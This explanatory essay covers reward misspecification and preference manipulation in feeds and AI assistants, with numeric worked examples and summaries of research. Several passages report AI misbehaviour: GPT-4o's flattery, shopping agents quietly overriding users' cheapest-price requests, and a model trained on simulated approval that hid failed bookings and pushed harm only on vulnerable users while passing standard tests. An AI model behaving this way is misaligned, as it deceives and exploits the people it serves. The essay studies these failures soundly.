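OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

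A new signal can do this even if it isn't wrong very often. Suppose Alice asks about her plan to quit her job. A frank answer scores 8 on the original reward and 5 on expected thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The frank answer has the higher combined score as long as thumbs ratings make up less than a third of the total weight. Above a third, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes the model more likely to flatter anyone who asks a similar question.

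OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The user test was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

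This is the company's own account. The company calls its diagnosis an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed. Later research supports the idea that people reward flattery. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They still rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that asked them which model they preferred would have received a clear but misleading answer.

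### Agents that act on inferred wealth

A feed or chatbot that misjudges Alice wastes her evening or gives her bad advice, and an agent that shops for her can also waste her money. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments on how 13 AI models use personal information when they recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes.

The experiments used 32 invented users, all named Alex, who covered every combination of five traits: rich or poor, senior or junior job, good or bad health, stable or disrupted life, and expensive or cheap neighbourhood. Every agent chose five recommendations from the same 200 options at fixed prices. Depending on the experiment, the agent had no personal information, a profile it could look up, or an inbox of ten emails. The requests did not mention income, so an agent that used only the request would have recommended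 equally expensive options to rich and poor users.

Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to the rich users in every category where they gave enough valid results. With access to the profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest average effect, recommending flights that cost $198 more and insurance that cost $284 more per month. For GPT-5.5, the differences were $92 and $122. More capable models did not reliably show smaller differences. In the GPT-5 family, the difference for flights rose with model size, from $13 for the smallest model to $74 for the middle one and $107 for the largest.

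The effect came mostly from recommending more expensive options to rich users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights costing $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor users. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less.

This may not be a mistake, since rich people often prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and a human assistant might assume the same. Requests for the cheapest flight are therefore the clearest test. For these, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones, a difference of $208, compared with only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Priyanshu and colleagues write that agents override people's stated preferences "in most cases", but of the three models whose results they give for this request, only Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on a large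 scale. The agents rarely told users that they had considered anything other than price. When users set a numerical limit, such as "under $200", the difference fell close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have correctly identified which users were rich but misjudged what they wanted. This error resembles the misspecification in a feed that treats clicks as preferences, except that here the user had explicitly said what they wanted.

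Hiding personal information did not reliably reduce the differences in price. When the researchers blocked the agents' access to financial details in the profile, the difference in flight prices almost disappeared, but blocking other details usually left the difference in place and sometimes increased it. Without employment information, GPT-5.5's difference for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more heavily on the remaining financial details. Even if no email stated a person's wealth, an agent could infer it from a tax filing or a newsletter about local house prices. Agents that could open only two emails often showed a larger difference than those that could read all ten. Claude Opus 4.8's difference for flights was $248 after two emails and $59 with the full inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and when limited to two emails, it opened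 both of the financial ones in 97% of trials.

These users were artificial, and most real people are neither as rich nor as poor as the two versions of Alex. Real inboxes also contain thousands of emails, which might make the financial ones less prominent or include many more of them. The experiments show that agents can use wealth in this way without being told to, but they can't show how much real customers overpay.

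### The comparison with unranked content

People who build recommenders often reply to critics that users would much rather have these recommendations than a random selection. They are surely right. Even in the first example above, where the model's errors were as large as the differences between clips, its choice was far better than a random one.

A chronological feed is a more serious alternative. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spent much less time there and were less likely to return. In experiments in 2020, such a feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. It also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds in these experiments used measures of quality as well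 as predicted engagement, so the rise in untrustworthy content doesn't show that ranking by engagement alone selects better content.

Time spent is weaker evidence that people prefer the ranked feed, because people can stay on a feed longer than they want to. Some people turn off YouTube's recommendations for that reason. But there is also little evidence that ordinary ranking changes seriously harm the average user. Cunningham and colleagues found that these changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Such experiments can miss larger effects on small groups, such as the effect of diet videos on people with eating disorders. They also can't detect changes that affect everyone, such as publishers making angrier posts because those posts rank higher.

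### Uncertainty, caution and surveys

A company can reduce the damage by tracking how uncertain its model's estimates are. In the first example, where errors and true values have the same spread, the best estimate of a clip's value is half its score. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the adjustment can change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one clip scores 4 with the usual error, and another scores 5 with errors twice as large. The best estimates are 2 and 1, so the clip with the lower score should come first. An agent that is unsure what Alice wants also has a reason to ask her, or at least to show her the cheapest flight beside the comfortable one.

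This works for errors the company knows about. But the clickbait clips would still come first, because the model has plenty of data on clicks and would predict with high confidence that people want them.

Cautious optimisation offers some protection even against unknown errors. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that a system should choose at random from its best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. If the feed in the clickbait example picks at random from the top 100 clips, only about one pick in ten is clickbait, and the average pick is worth about 1.4 to Alice, compared with −0.5 for the best-scoring piece of clickbait. But if the model is accurate, caution gives up much of the possible benefit. Without any clickbait, the average pick would be worth 1.8, while the top clip would be worth 3.2. Caution makes the most sense when a company has reason to distrust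 its highest scores or when a decision is hard to reverse. It becomes less attractive as models improve, which may tempt companies to drop it too early.

Surveys can reveal errors that a company would miss by looking only at behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen users how well a video they have just watched matches their interests. The answers showed that only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching a user's interests actually did. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, Meta used the model's predictions to promote some videos modestly and demote others. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Engagement, the company's usual measure, rose by 5.2%, so in this case it improved along with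 the survey ratings.

The result is promising, but survey answers are hard to predict. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers was typically around 0.2, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Choosing the videos with the highest predicted answers out of thousands brings back the optimizer's curse. The wording of the question also matters. Several platforms found that people answered differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. And asking whether a video was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that the answers hardly separate good videos from very good ones.

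The GPT-4o update illustrates that asking users doesn't correct an error if their answers contain the same error as the data the company already has. A thumbs-up and a good result in a user test both measure whether someone liked an answer at the time. Asking users a week later whether the advice had been any good would have been more likely to expose the problem.

Companies also choose which question to ask. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), all at Meta, tested a question about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. In 63,708 responses from 18 countries, it predicted next-day returns better than questions about interest or about whether a video was worth people's time. Answers to the return question and the "worth your time" question had a correlation of 0.63. There could still be many videos that people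 would come back for but not consider worth their time, and a feed that ranked by predicted returns would tend to show them.

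## How acting on preferences can change them

People who keep watching videos they don't consider worth their time may come to like them. A *preference shift* is a change that a system causes in what its users want. It creates a problem for any company that rewards its software for satisfying users, because the software can do better either by finding things that suit a user's tastes or by moving those tastes towards things that are easier to supply. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a company tries many rankings and keeps the ones that raise satisfaction over a month, it will keep some that work by changing what users want.

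Suppose software chooses what Alice's feed shows her for ten days. If it shows her astronomy, which she likes now, each day is worth 5 to her, for a total of 50. It could instead spend the first day introducing her to a long-running celebrity feud. She gets nothing out of that day, but it leaves her hooked, and each of the remaining nine days is worth 8 to her by her new taste, for a total of 72. By her old taste, each of those nine days is worth only 1, for a total of 9. Software that adds up Alice's satisfaction as she feels it each day will choose the feud, while software that scores every day by her original taste will choose astronomy.

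### A reward function that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem formally. Most models of reinforcement learning give a person one fixed reward function. This one adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate an outcome. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The value of an action a is R_θ(a), so it depends on which state of mind is used to rate the action.

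Anyone who designs such a system has to decide whose ratings to add up. Two of the options are:

each day's own taste: R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + … + R_θ₁₀(a₁₀)

the starting taste: R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₁(a₂) + … + R_θ₁(a₁₀)

These sums are 72 and 9 for the feud. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In their own example, which is harsher than Alice's, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories so much that he does not want to see them even if he later becomes a believer. The first one he sees scores −100 but converts him, and each one after that scores +100. If each step is scored by Bob's taste at the time, the total from converting him is positive from the third step on.

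The result depends on how far ahead the software looks. For Alice, the feud scores lower over one day (0 against 5) and two days (8 against 10), but higher over three (16 against 15). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two tastes and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that adds up each day's satisfaction and looks far enough ahead will cause the change.

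A system that optimizes only for the short term can still influence users in harmful ways, because some influence increases engagement immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait raises clicks today but makes people distrust their recommendations. YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

### Whose taste should judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve a person whose preferences can change. The table applies them to Alice, assuming her taste would have stayed the same without the system.

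| Definition | Whose rating counts | Choice for Alice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her taste on each day | Feud | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | Her taste at the end | Feud | Ignores what she wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | Her taste at the start | Astronomy | Locks in the starting taste, even a bad one |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the system | Astronomy | Gives up on helping her improve her tastes |
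| Constrained real-time | Her taste on each day, but the system may not alter it | Astronomy | Forbids welcome changes too |
| Myopic | Her taste today, ignoring later days | Astronomy | Overlooks later harm |
| Privileged | One taste that somebody has declared correct | Depends on that choice | Somebody has to make the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every taste she could come to have | Often neither | Usually too cautious |

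Some of these resemble current practice only loosely. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time uses something like real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after they have read it and been affected by it.

Whether initial reward is safe depends on when the company builds its model of Alice. If it does so after she is hooked on the feud, it will keep her there permanently. Updating the model may not help, because she will ask for more of the same. Initial reward can even cause unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he starts. Natural shifts and privileged reward can fail in the same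 way.

A myopic system doesn't change Alice's taste only because the first day of the feud is dull. If that day were worth 6 to her instead of 0, the system would choose the feud over astronomy and change her taste without accounting for the consequences.

Unambiguous improvement allows a system to act only if every taste Alice could come to have rates the result at least as highly as having no system. Suppose that without the system she would get a chronological feed worth 4 a day by either taste, and that her new taste would value astronomy at 2 a day. Over ten days, the feud fails by her old taste (9 against 40) and astronomy fails by her new one (20 against 40). Every mixture of the two also fails, so the company has to leave her with the chronological feed. This seems too strict, because it rules out astronomy on the basis of a taste Alice would never develop if the company showed her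 astronomy.

### Changes that people want

The same numbers could describe a feed that introduces Alice to opera instead of the feud. It spends day one on a dry introduction that she gets nothing out of, and afterwards she loves opera. Few people would object, and she might be grateful. But any formula that uses only the numbers must rate the opera and the feud the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their conspiracy example, where changing the story can make the influence look desirable.

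Teachers and therapists often try to change what people want, and an AI tutor that never did this would be a poor tutor. A rule against all influence on preferences would therefore forbid much of what people want from AI.

One way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to ask whether the person wanted to change. If Alice signs up for an opera course, she has chosen to acquire a new taste. The formal model can't express this directly, because its reward functions rate actions and outcomes, not moves from one reward function to another. Adding such ratings would help with cases like Alice's. But people are also glad of changes they never asked for, as when an adult is grateful for piano lessons they hated as a child.

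Asking people afterwards whether they are happy is less reliable, because someone hooked on a feud may also say yes. It seems more useful to ask how the change came about. If Alice would lose interest in the feud once she learned why the feed had introduced it, that counts against the change. Learning how a teacher chose the first opera, by contrast, would probably not put her off opera. This test still requires a judgement about which facts ought to matter to her.

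People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it, and this gives Carroll and colleagues some hope. But Alice's friends usually gain nothing if she becomes easier to please.

### Models trained on simulated approval

The examples above show which behavior would benefit a system, but not whether ordinary training would produce it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process until approval stopped rising. The conversations concerned personal problems, failed bookings, risky decisions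 and politics.

When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, harmful conduct appeared within a few rounds of training. The model supported users' self-destructive wishes, hid failed bookings and agreed with extreme political opinions. The researchers then made most users in the conversations about personal problems more sensible, but even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. A tester who read 50 random conversations would expect to find only one susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

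The remedies helped only partly. Even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data, it did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. But in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of booking.

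These users were artificial, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of them were unrealistic. In the conversations about risky decisions, for example, users who took the harmful option had a good experience and rated the model more highly afterwards. Most of the results show a model exploiting weaknesses that users already had rather than changing their preferences. The risky decisions come closest to a preference shift, because those users began undecided and the model made them more likely to go ahead. Real approval ratings can also cause problems, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update suggests, but the update does not show how often models would learn to target vulnerable people.

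### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence about real users comes from experiments that changed people's feeds and then surveyed their political attitudes. Academics and Meta jointly ran two of these experiments during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested chronological feeds, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested feeds with fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings.

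Three later experiments did not need a platform's cooperation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to show people fewer or more posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic views. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to test five rankings designed mainly to favour constructive posts or reliable news.

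| Experiment | Participants | Length of change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on: 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news. Algorithm off: no significant change |
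| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 7 days | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 points warmer with fewer hostile posts and 2.5 points colder with more, out of 100 |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit | Up to 6 months | Hostility between parties 0.027 standard deviations lower |

The Facebook results leave open the possibility that feeds affect attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effect that Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter of that size. Politics also made up only about 7% of the typical Facebook user's feed. The experiment replaced like-minded posts mostly with posts from politically mixed sources, not from the other side. It didn't change participants' friends, the television they watched or the posts they had seen in earlier years.

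On X, switching the algorithm on had a clearer effect. People who moved to it from the chronological feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Their party loyalties and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, but far fewer from news organisations.

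The experiment by Stray and colleagues raises a question about whose preferences should count. People in the new feeds felt a little warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, but they also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially when the ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The less divisive feed may have been worse by the tastes they already had. The researchers acknowledge that changing attitudes on purpose raises ethical questions, and say they aim to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. In the formal model's terms, they chose a privileged reward. A platform that kept its existing ranking would still influence people, so it would face the same question.

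The effect was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues note that the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, equivalent to about two and a half years of the national increase. That sounds much larger, although both figures describe the same experiment. They also tested ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests, chance would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The finding is more credible because all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

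### Changed exposure or changed preferences

A new ranking may change people's survey answers only while they keep seeing it. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Their feelings towards the other party were still changed, but that survey took place only a day after the experiment ended. In the other four experiments, people answered the surveys while their feeds were still different. None of the five can show whether changes in attitude would have lasted for months after the feeds returned to normal.

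The results on X show how hard it is to separate exposure from preferences. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds even if they switched back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since people who had used it for years already followed the accounts it had suggested.

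Following an account could mean that someone's taste has changed, or it could simply keep certain posts in front of them. Researchers could test this by restoring the old list of accounts for half of these users and surveying everyone a few months later. If the views of those with restored lists went back to what they had been, the algorithm had mainly changed what they saw. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off could also have a simpler explanation, because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and people who choose that feed may react differently to an algorithm.

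When Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 54% to 36%, people became more likely to engage with the ones they still saw. This suggests that some tastes are stable. People may have wanted such posts as much as before, and so engaged with a larger share of a smaller number, although the remaining posts could also have been better.

These experiments are good evidence that feeds can change some political attitudes, usually by a small amount. They did not test whether any company's software has learned to change people because the change makes them easier to satisfy. X's algorithm increased engagement, but it could have done so just by choosing more engaging posts.

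### Deference to AI assistants

An assistant can influence a person's preferences more directly than a feed, because people ask it what they should do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It used AI models to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. For value judgements, occasionally asking Claude's opinion on a moral question counted as mild, regularly relying on it to judge right and wrong as moderate, and handing over moral judgement altogether as severe.

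Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and the times to send them, and apparently used the messages word for word.

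These figures measure the risk of harm. Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, for example when someone regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted and said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. But people who regret following advice may never return to say so, and those whose values have changed may have no regrets. The ratings are also rough. The researchers report that over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would pass that test for everything except severe cases.

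Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a driver who relies on satellite navigation loses a skill but still decides where to go. Asking an assistant whether you should be sorry is riskier than asking it to word an apology, when you may already know exactly what you want to say.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models on user approval could therefore encourage more of these conversations, although people may have good reasons for wanting to defer. Such conversations became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

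Deference also makes preferences harder to learn. Suppose Alice asks her assistant whether to forgive Ben, accepts its advice not to, and later explains her decision in the assistant's words. A model fitted to her messages will learn the assistant's judgement as if it were her own preference, and the assistant may use that judgement to advise her the next time she asks about Ben.

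## What companies have reason to optimise

A company that knew exactly what Alice values might not give it to her. Its model can predict how she will respond to each video, but the company decides which response to aim for. It may earn more from a video she finishes than from one she is glad she watched.

### A recommender with perfect knowledge

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender that offers each user one of 1,000 new videos each day and earns a point if the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features related to what people value, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, all between 0 and 1. Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user on the value features, and Δ_p is the distance on the weakness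 features, so a video with a small Δ_p uses tricks that work well on that user.

chance of watching to the end = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

benefit of watching = 10 − 100·Δ_R²

A video with zero benefit is as good as whatever else the user would have done with the time, so a video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. Weaknesses affect whether people watch, but not how much they benefit.

Suppose the recommender has two videos for Alice:

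| Video | Δ_R | Δ_p | Chance of watching | Benefit if watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy talk | 0.2 | 0.6 | 67% | +6 |
| Game clip with a cliffhanger | 0.4 | 0.1 | 84% | −6 |

The system picks the game clip. Its information about Alice is correct, and with the same information it would pick the astronomy talk if the company had set it to maximise her benefit.

Across 150 simulated users, a recommender with information on both their values and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but the average benefit was about −2.4. Another recommender always offered the video that best matched the user's values. Users finished only about 46% of those videos, but the average benefit was about +3.

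The −2.4 follows almost directly from the formulas. A 77% chance of watching corresponds to a total mismatch (Δ_R² + Δ_p²) of about 0.26. The formula weights values and weaknesses equally, so about half of that is a mismatch with values, which makes each watched video worth about −3.1. People watch 77% of the videos, so the average across all of them is −2.4.

The result also depends on how valuable people's time is. If users had little else to do, and watching were worth 30 − 100·Δ_R², the average benefit would be about 13 with the recommender that maximises viewing and 12 with the one that matches values, because people finish more of the videos that exploit their weaknesses. A recommender that maximised benefit would do at least as well as either, since it would account for both how good a video is and whether the user will watch it.

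Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that started with partial knowledge of users and learned the rest from what they watched. The one that knew only users' values did the least harm at first, but got worse as it learned their weaknesses. The one that knew only their weaknesses exploited them at first, but improved as it learned their values. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's weaknesses than their values. A system that knows only people's values has to offer something worthwhile to get their attention, which a system that knows only their weaknesses can't do.

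The simulation supports this only for the early period, because the recommenders that maximised viewing all moved towards −2.4. Keeping weaknesses out of the data delays the harm but does not prevent it. It could also make an honest company's service worse, since an assistant that doesn't know Alice gives in to game clips at midnight may conclude that she values them.

### The 2016 debate about incentives

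A company might still choose to maximise benefit to users out of self-interest. Gorman and Armstrong argue that serving people's true preferences is in a company's long-term interest, because giving them whatever they click on can eventually drive away customers, damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits.

Christiano defended a similar view in the comments under the December 2016 post that proposed ranking feeds by users' considered judgements. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that within five years, Google or Facebook would have a service that surveyed users in detail about what to show them and explicitly optimised for their answers. He expected this to cost little advertising revenue and improve a company's public image. He also argued that owners and engineers sometimes act to make the world better, and that if Google moved first, Facebook would look bad to its users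 and potential recruits.

Christiano also made a stronger claim, that at equilibrium services like Facebook maximise total welfare and take their share as something like a payment. The idea is that a company forgoes profit by running a wasteful feed. If a better feed would be worth €5 more to Alice, the company could provide it, charge her €2 and leave both of them better off.

A reader replied that markets maximise welfare only under rather specific conditions, and gave monopoly as the standard counterexample. Suppose a better feed costs €1 a month per user to provide, and is worth €10 to Alice and €4 to Ben. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price makes a profit of €9 by charging €10, but only €6 by charging €4. It therefore charges €10, and Ben goes without a feed he values at four times its cost. The bargain with Alice can fail too, if she can't tell in advance that the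 new feed would be better for her.

The reader also thought Facebook's record was the best guide to its future. The company must have known about the complaints for years, yet still weighed its user panel's verdicts against engagement and advertising revenue.

The forecast came true only in a weak sense. Facebook used surveys to help define "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, and in April 2021 it announced that it would use more survey feedback in its ranking, but survey answers remained one input among many. After the five years, *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, an article by researchers in WIRED, still described a feed that would respond to people's feedback over several months as an experiment for volunteers.

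Meta's 2026 survey of Reels users is more favourable to Christiano's view, but satisfaction and engagement rose together, so the company didn't have to choose between them. Zuckerberg faced that choice in 2020, when he said he would not extend a change that reduced false content if it significantly reduced interactions. On this evidence, the reader's pessimism was more accurate.

Some optimists think companies don't optimise for value to users because they lack good measures of it, and would give up some short-term growth if they had a well-tested one. This is plausible where the benefits eventually show up in watch time or revenue, as they did when YouTube demoted trashy videos. Otherwise, a company could use a better measure to see how much its users were losing, but would still have no commercial reason to change.

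### How better data can turn into manipulation

Economists have studied when a company gains by helping its users and when it gains by misleading them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that offers a user one product at a time. A good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one 0. The price equals the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good. Using a bad product normally produces bad news sooner or later, and then the user stops paying for it. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning they produce no bad news until the gloss wears off. One example is a mobile game that lets players succeed early and then sells them extras.

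Suppose that half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. Users know these proportions and will pay 0.50 for any product. If the platform also knows only these proportions, users break even on average.

Now suppose that data from similar people tell the platform which products are glossy. It knows that every glossy product is bad, and that any other product has a 67% chance of being good. What it does next depends on how long the gloss lasts:

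- If the gloss wears off quickly, users soon discover that a glossy product is bad and stop buying it. The platform earns more by offering the others, so users start out paying 0.50 for something worth 0.67 on average.
- If the gloss lasts, the glossy product is the safer one to sell, because the other has a one-in-three chance of being bad and producing bad news. The user sees nothing wrong and grows more confident, and the price climbs from 0.50 towards 0.67 for a product that is worth nothing.

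The platform's profits rise in both cases, so higher profits after a company improves its data don't show whether its customers are better off.

More choice can make manipulation worse. In this example each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the platform has at least one glossy product 44% of the time if it stocks two, and 94% if it stocks ten. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss lasts long enough and users start with similar opinions of all the products, adding a product raises profits and lowers users' welfare.

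The manipulation works only because users don't realise how much the platform knows. If they did, they could take it as a warning when the platform offered anything but the product they already rated highest, and the platform couldn't use its extra information. Most real people are probably somewhere between unaware and fully aware. The model also assumes that the data reveal gloss but nothing else about quality, which leaves out much of the good that data can do.

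Even so, the model makes Gorman and Armstrong's claim about weaknesses less convincing. A platform that knows which products mislead people can steer them elsewhere, and has reason to when people would soon discover they had been misled. Alice discovers a bad restaurant the same evening, but a bad insurance policy may look fine until she makes a claim years later. Manipulation should therefore be most profitable for insurance, investments, supplements and other products that people rarely get to judge.

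### Advertising, subscriptions and commission

How a company makes money affects which of a user's responses it wants to predict. Suppose Alice asks an assistant about her uncomfortable mattress, and the best advice is to keep it and buy a €40 cover.

| Source of income | What the company earns from | How it can go wrong for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts, paid by view | Each advert she sees | It keeps her talking longer than she needs |
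| Adverts, paid by click or purchase | Each click or purchase | It draws her towards things she didn't need |
| Subscription | Each month that she keeps paying | It makes leaving difficult, or flatters her |
| Commission | Each sale, often as a share of the price | It recommends the dearer product |

With a 5% commission, the company earns €2 if Alice buys the cover and €40 if she buys an €800 mattress. The platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model has a similar incentive, because it earns money only when someone buys. Commission works better if the company has to repay it when Alice returns the product, but this helps only if she notices the problem before the return deadline.

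A subscription of €20 a month brings in the same amount whichever Alice buys, so the company has no direct reason to prefer the mattress. She also has to decide every month whether the service is worth paying for, which is closer to a considered judgement than a click is. But people may keep paying because they forget to cancel, or because an assistant that has stored years of notes about them is hard to replace. With a flat fee, the company also saves money when subscribers ask fewer questions. A subscription doesn't remove the incentive to flatter people either. ChatGPT carried no adverts when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, and people were more willing to return to flattering models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

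The main argument for advertising is that it funds the service for people who can't or won't subscribe. Most users of social media and AI assistants pay nothing, and a company that gave up adverts would probably have to limit the service they get. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan can turn adverts off without paying, but they then get fewer messages a day and may lose tools such as image generation.

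### Adverts in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By 21 October, adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. These rates project a short period of sales over a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates them. Even $3 billion a year is only about $2.50 per weekly user, which leaves plenty of room to sell more.

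The adverts appear below ChatGPT's answers with a label. To choose them, the software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings to find matching adverts, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains. A language model also reads the chat and suggests adverts. Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing conversations where their product might be relevant. If Alice has personalised adverts turned on, the software can also use her past chats, saved memories and reactions to earlier adverts. If she turns personalisation off, it still uses her current conversation.

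OpenAI shows no adverts in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to people it believes are under 18. Personalised adverts were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

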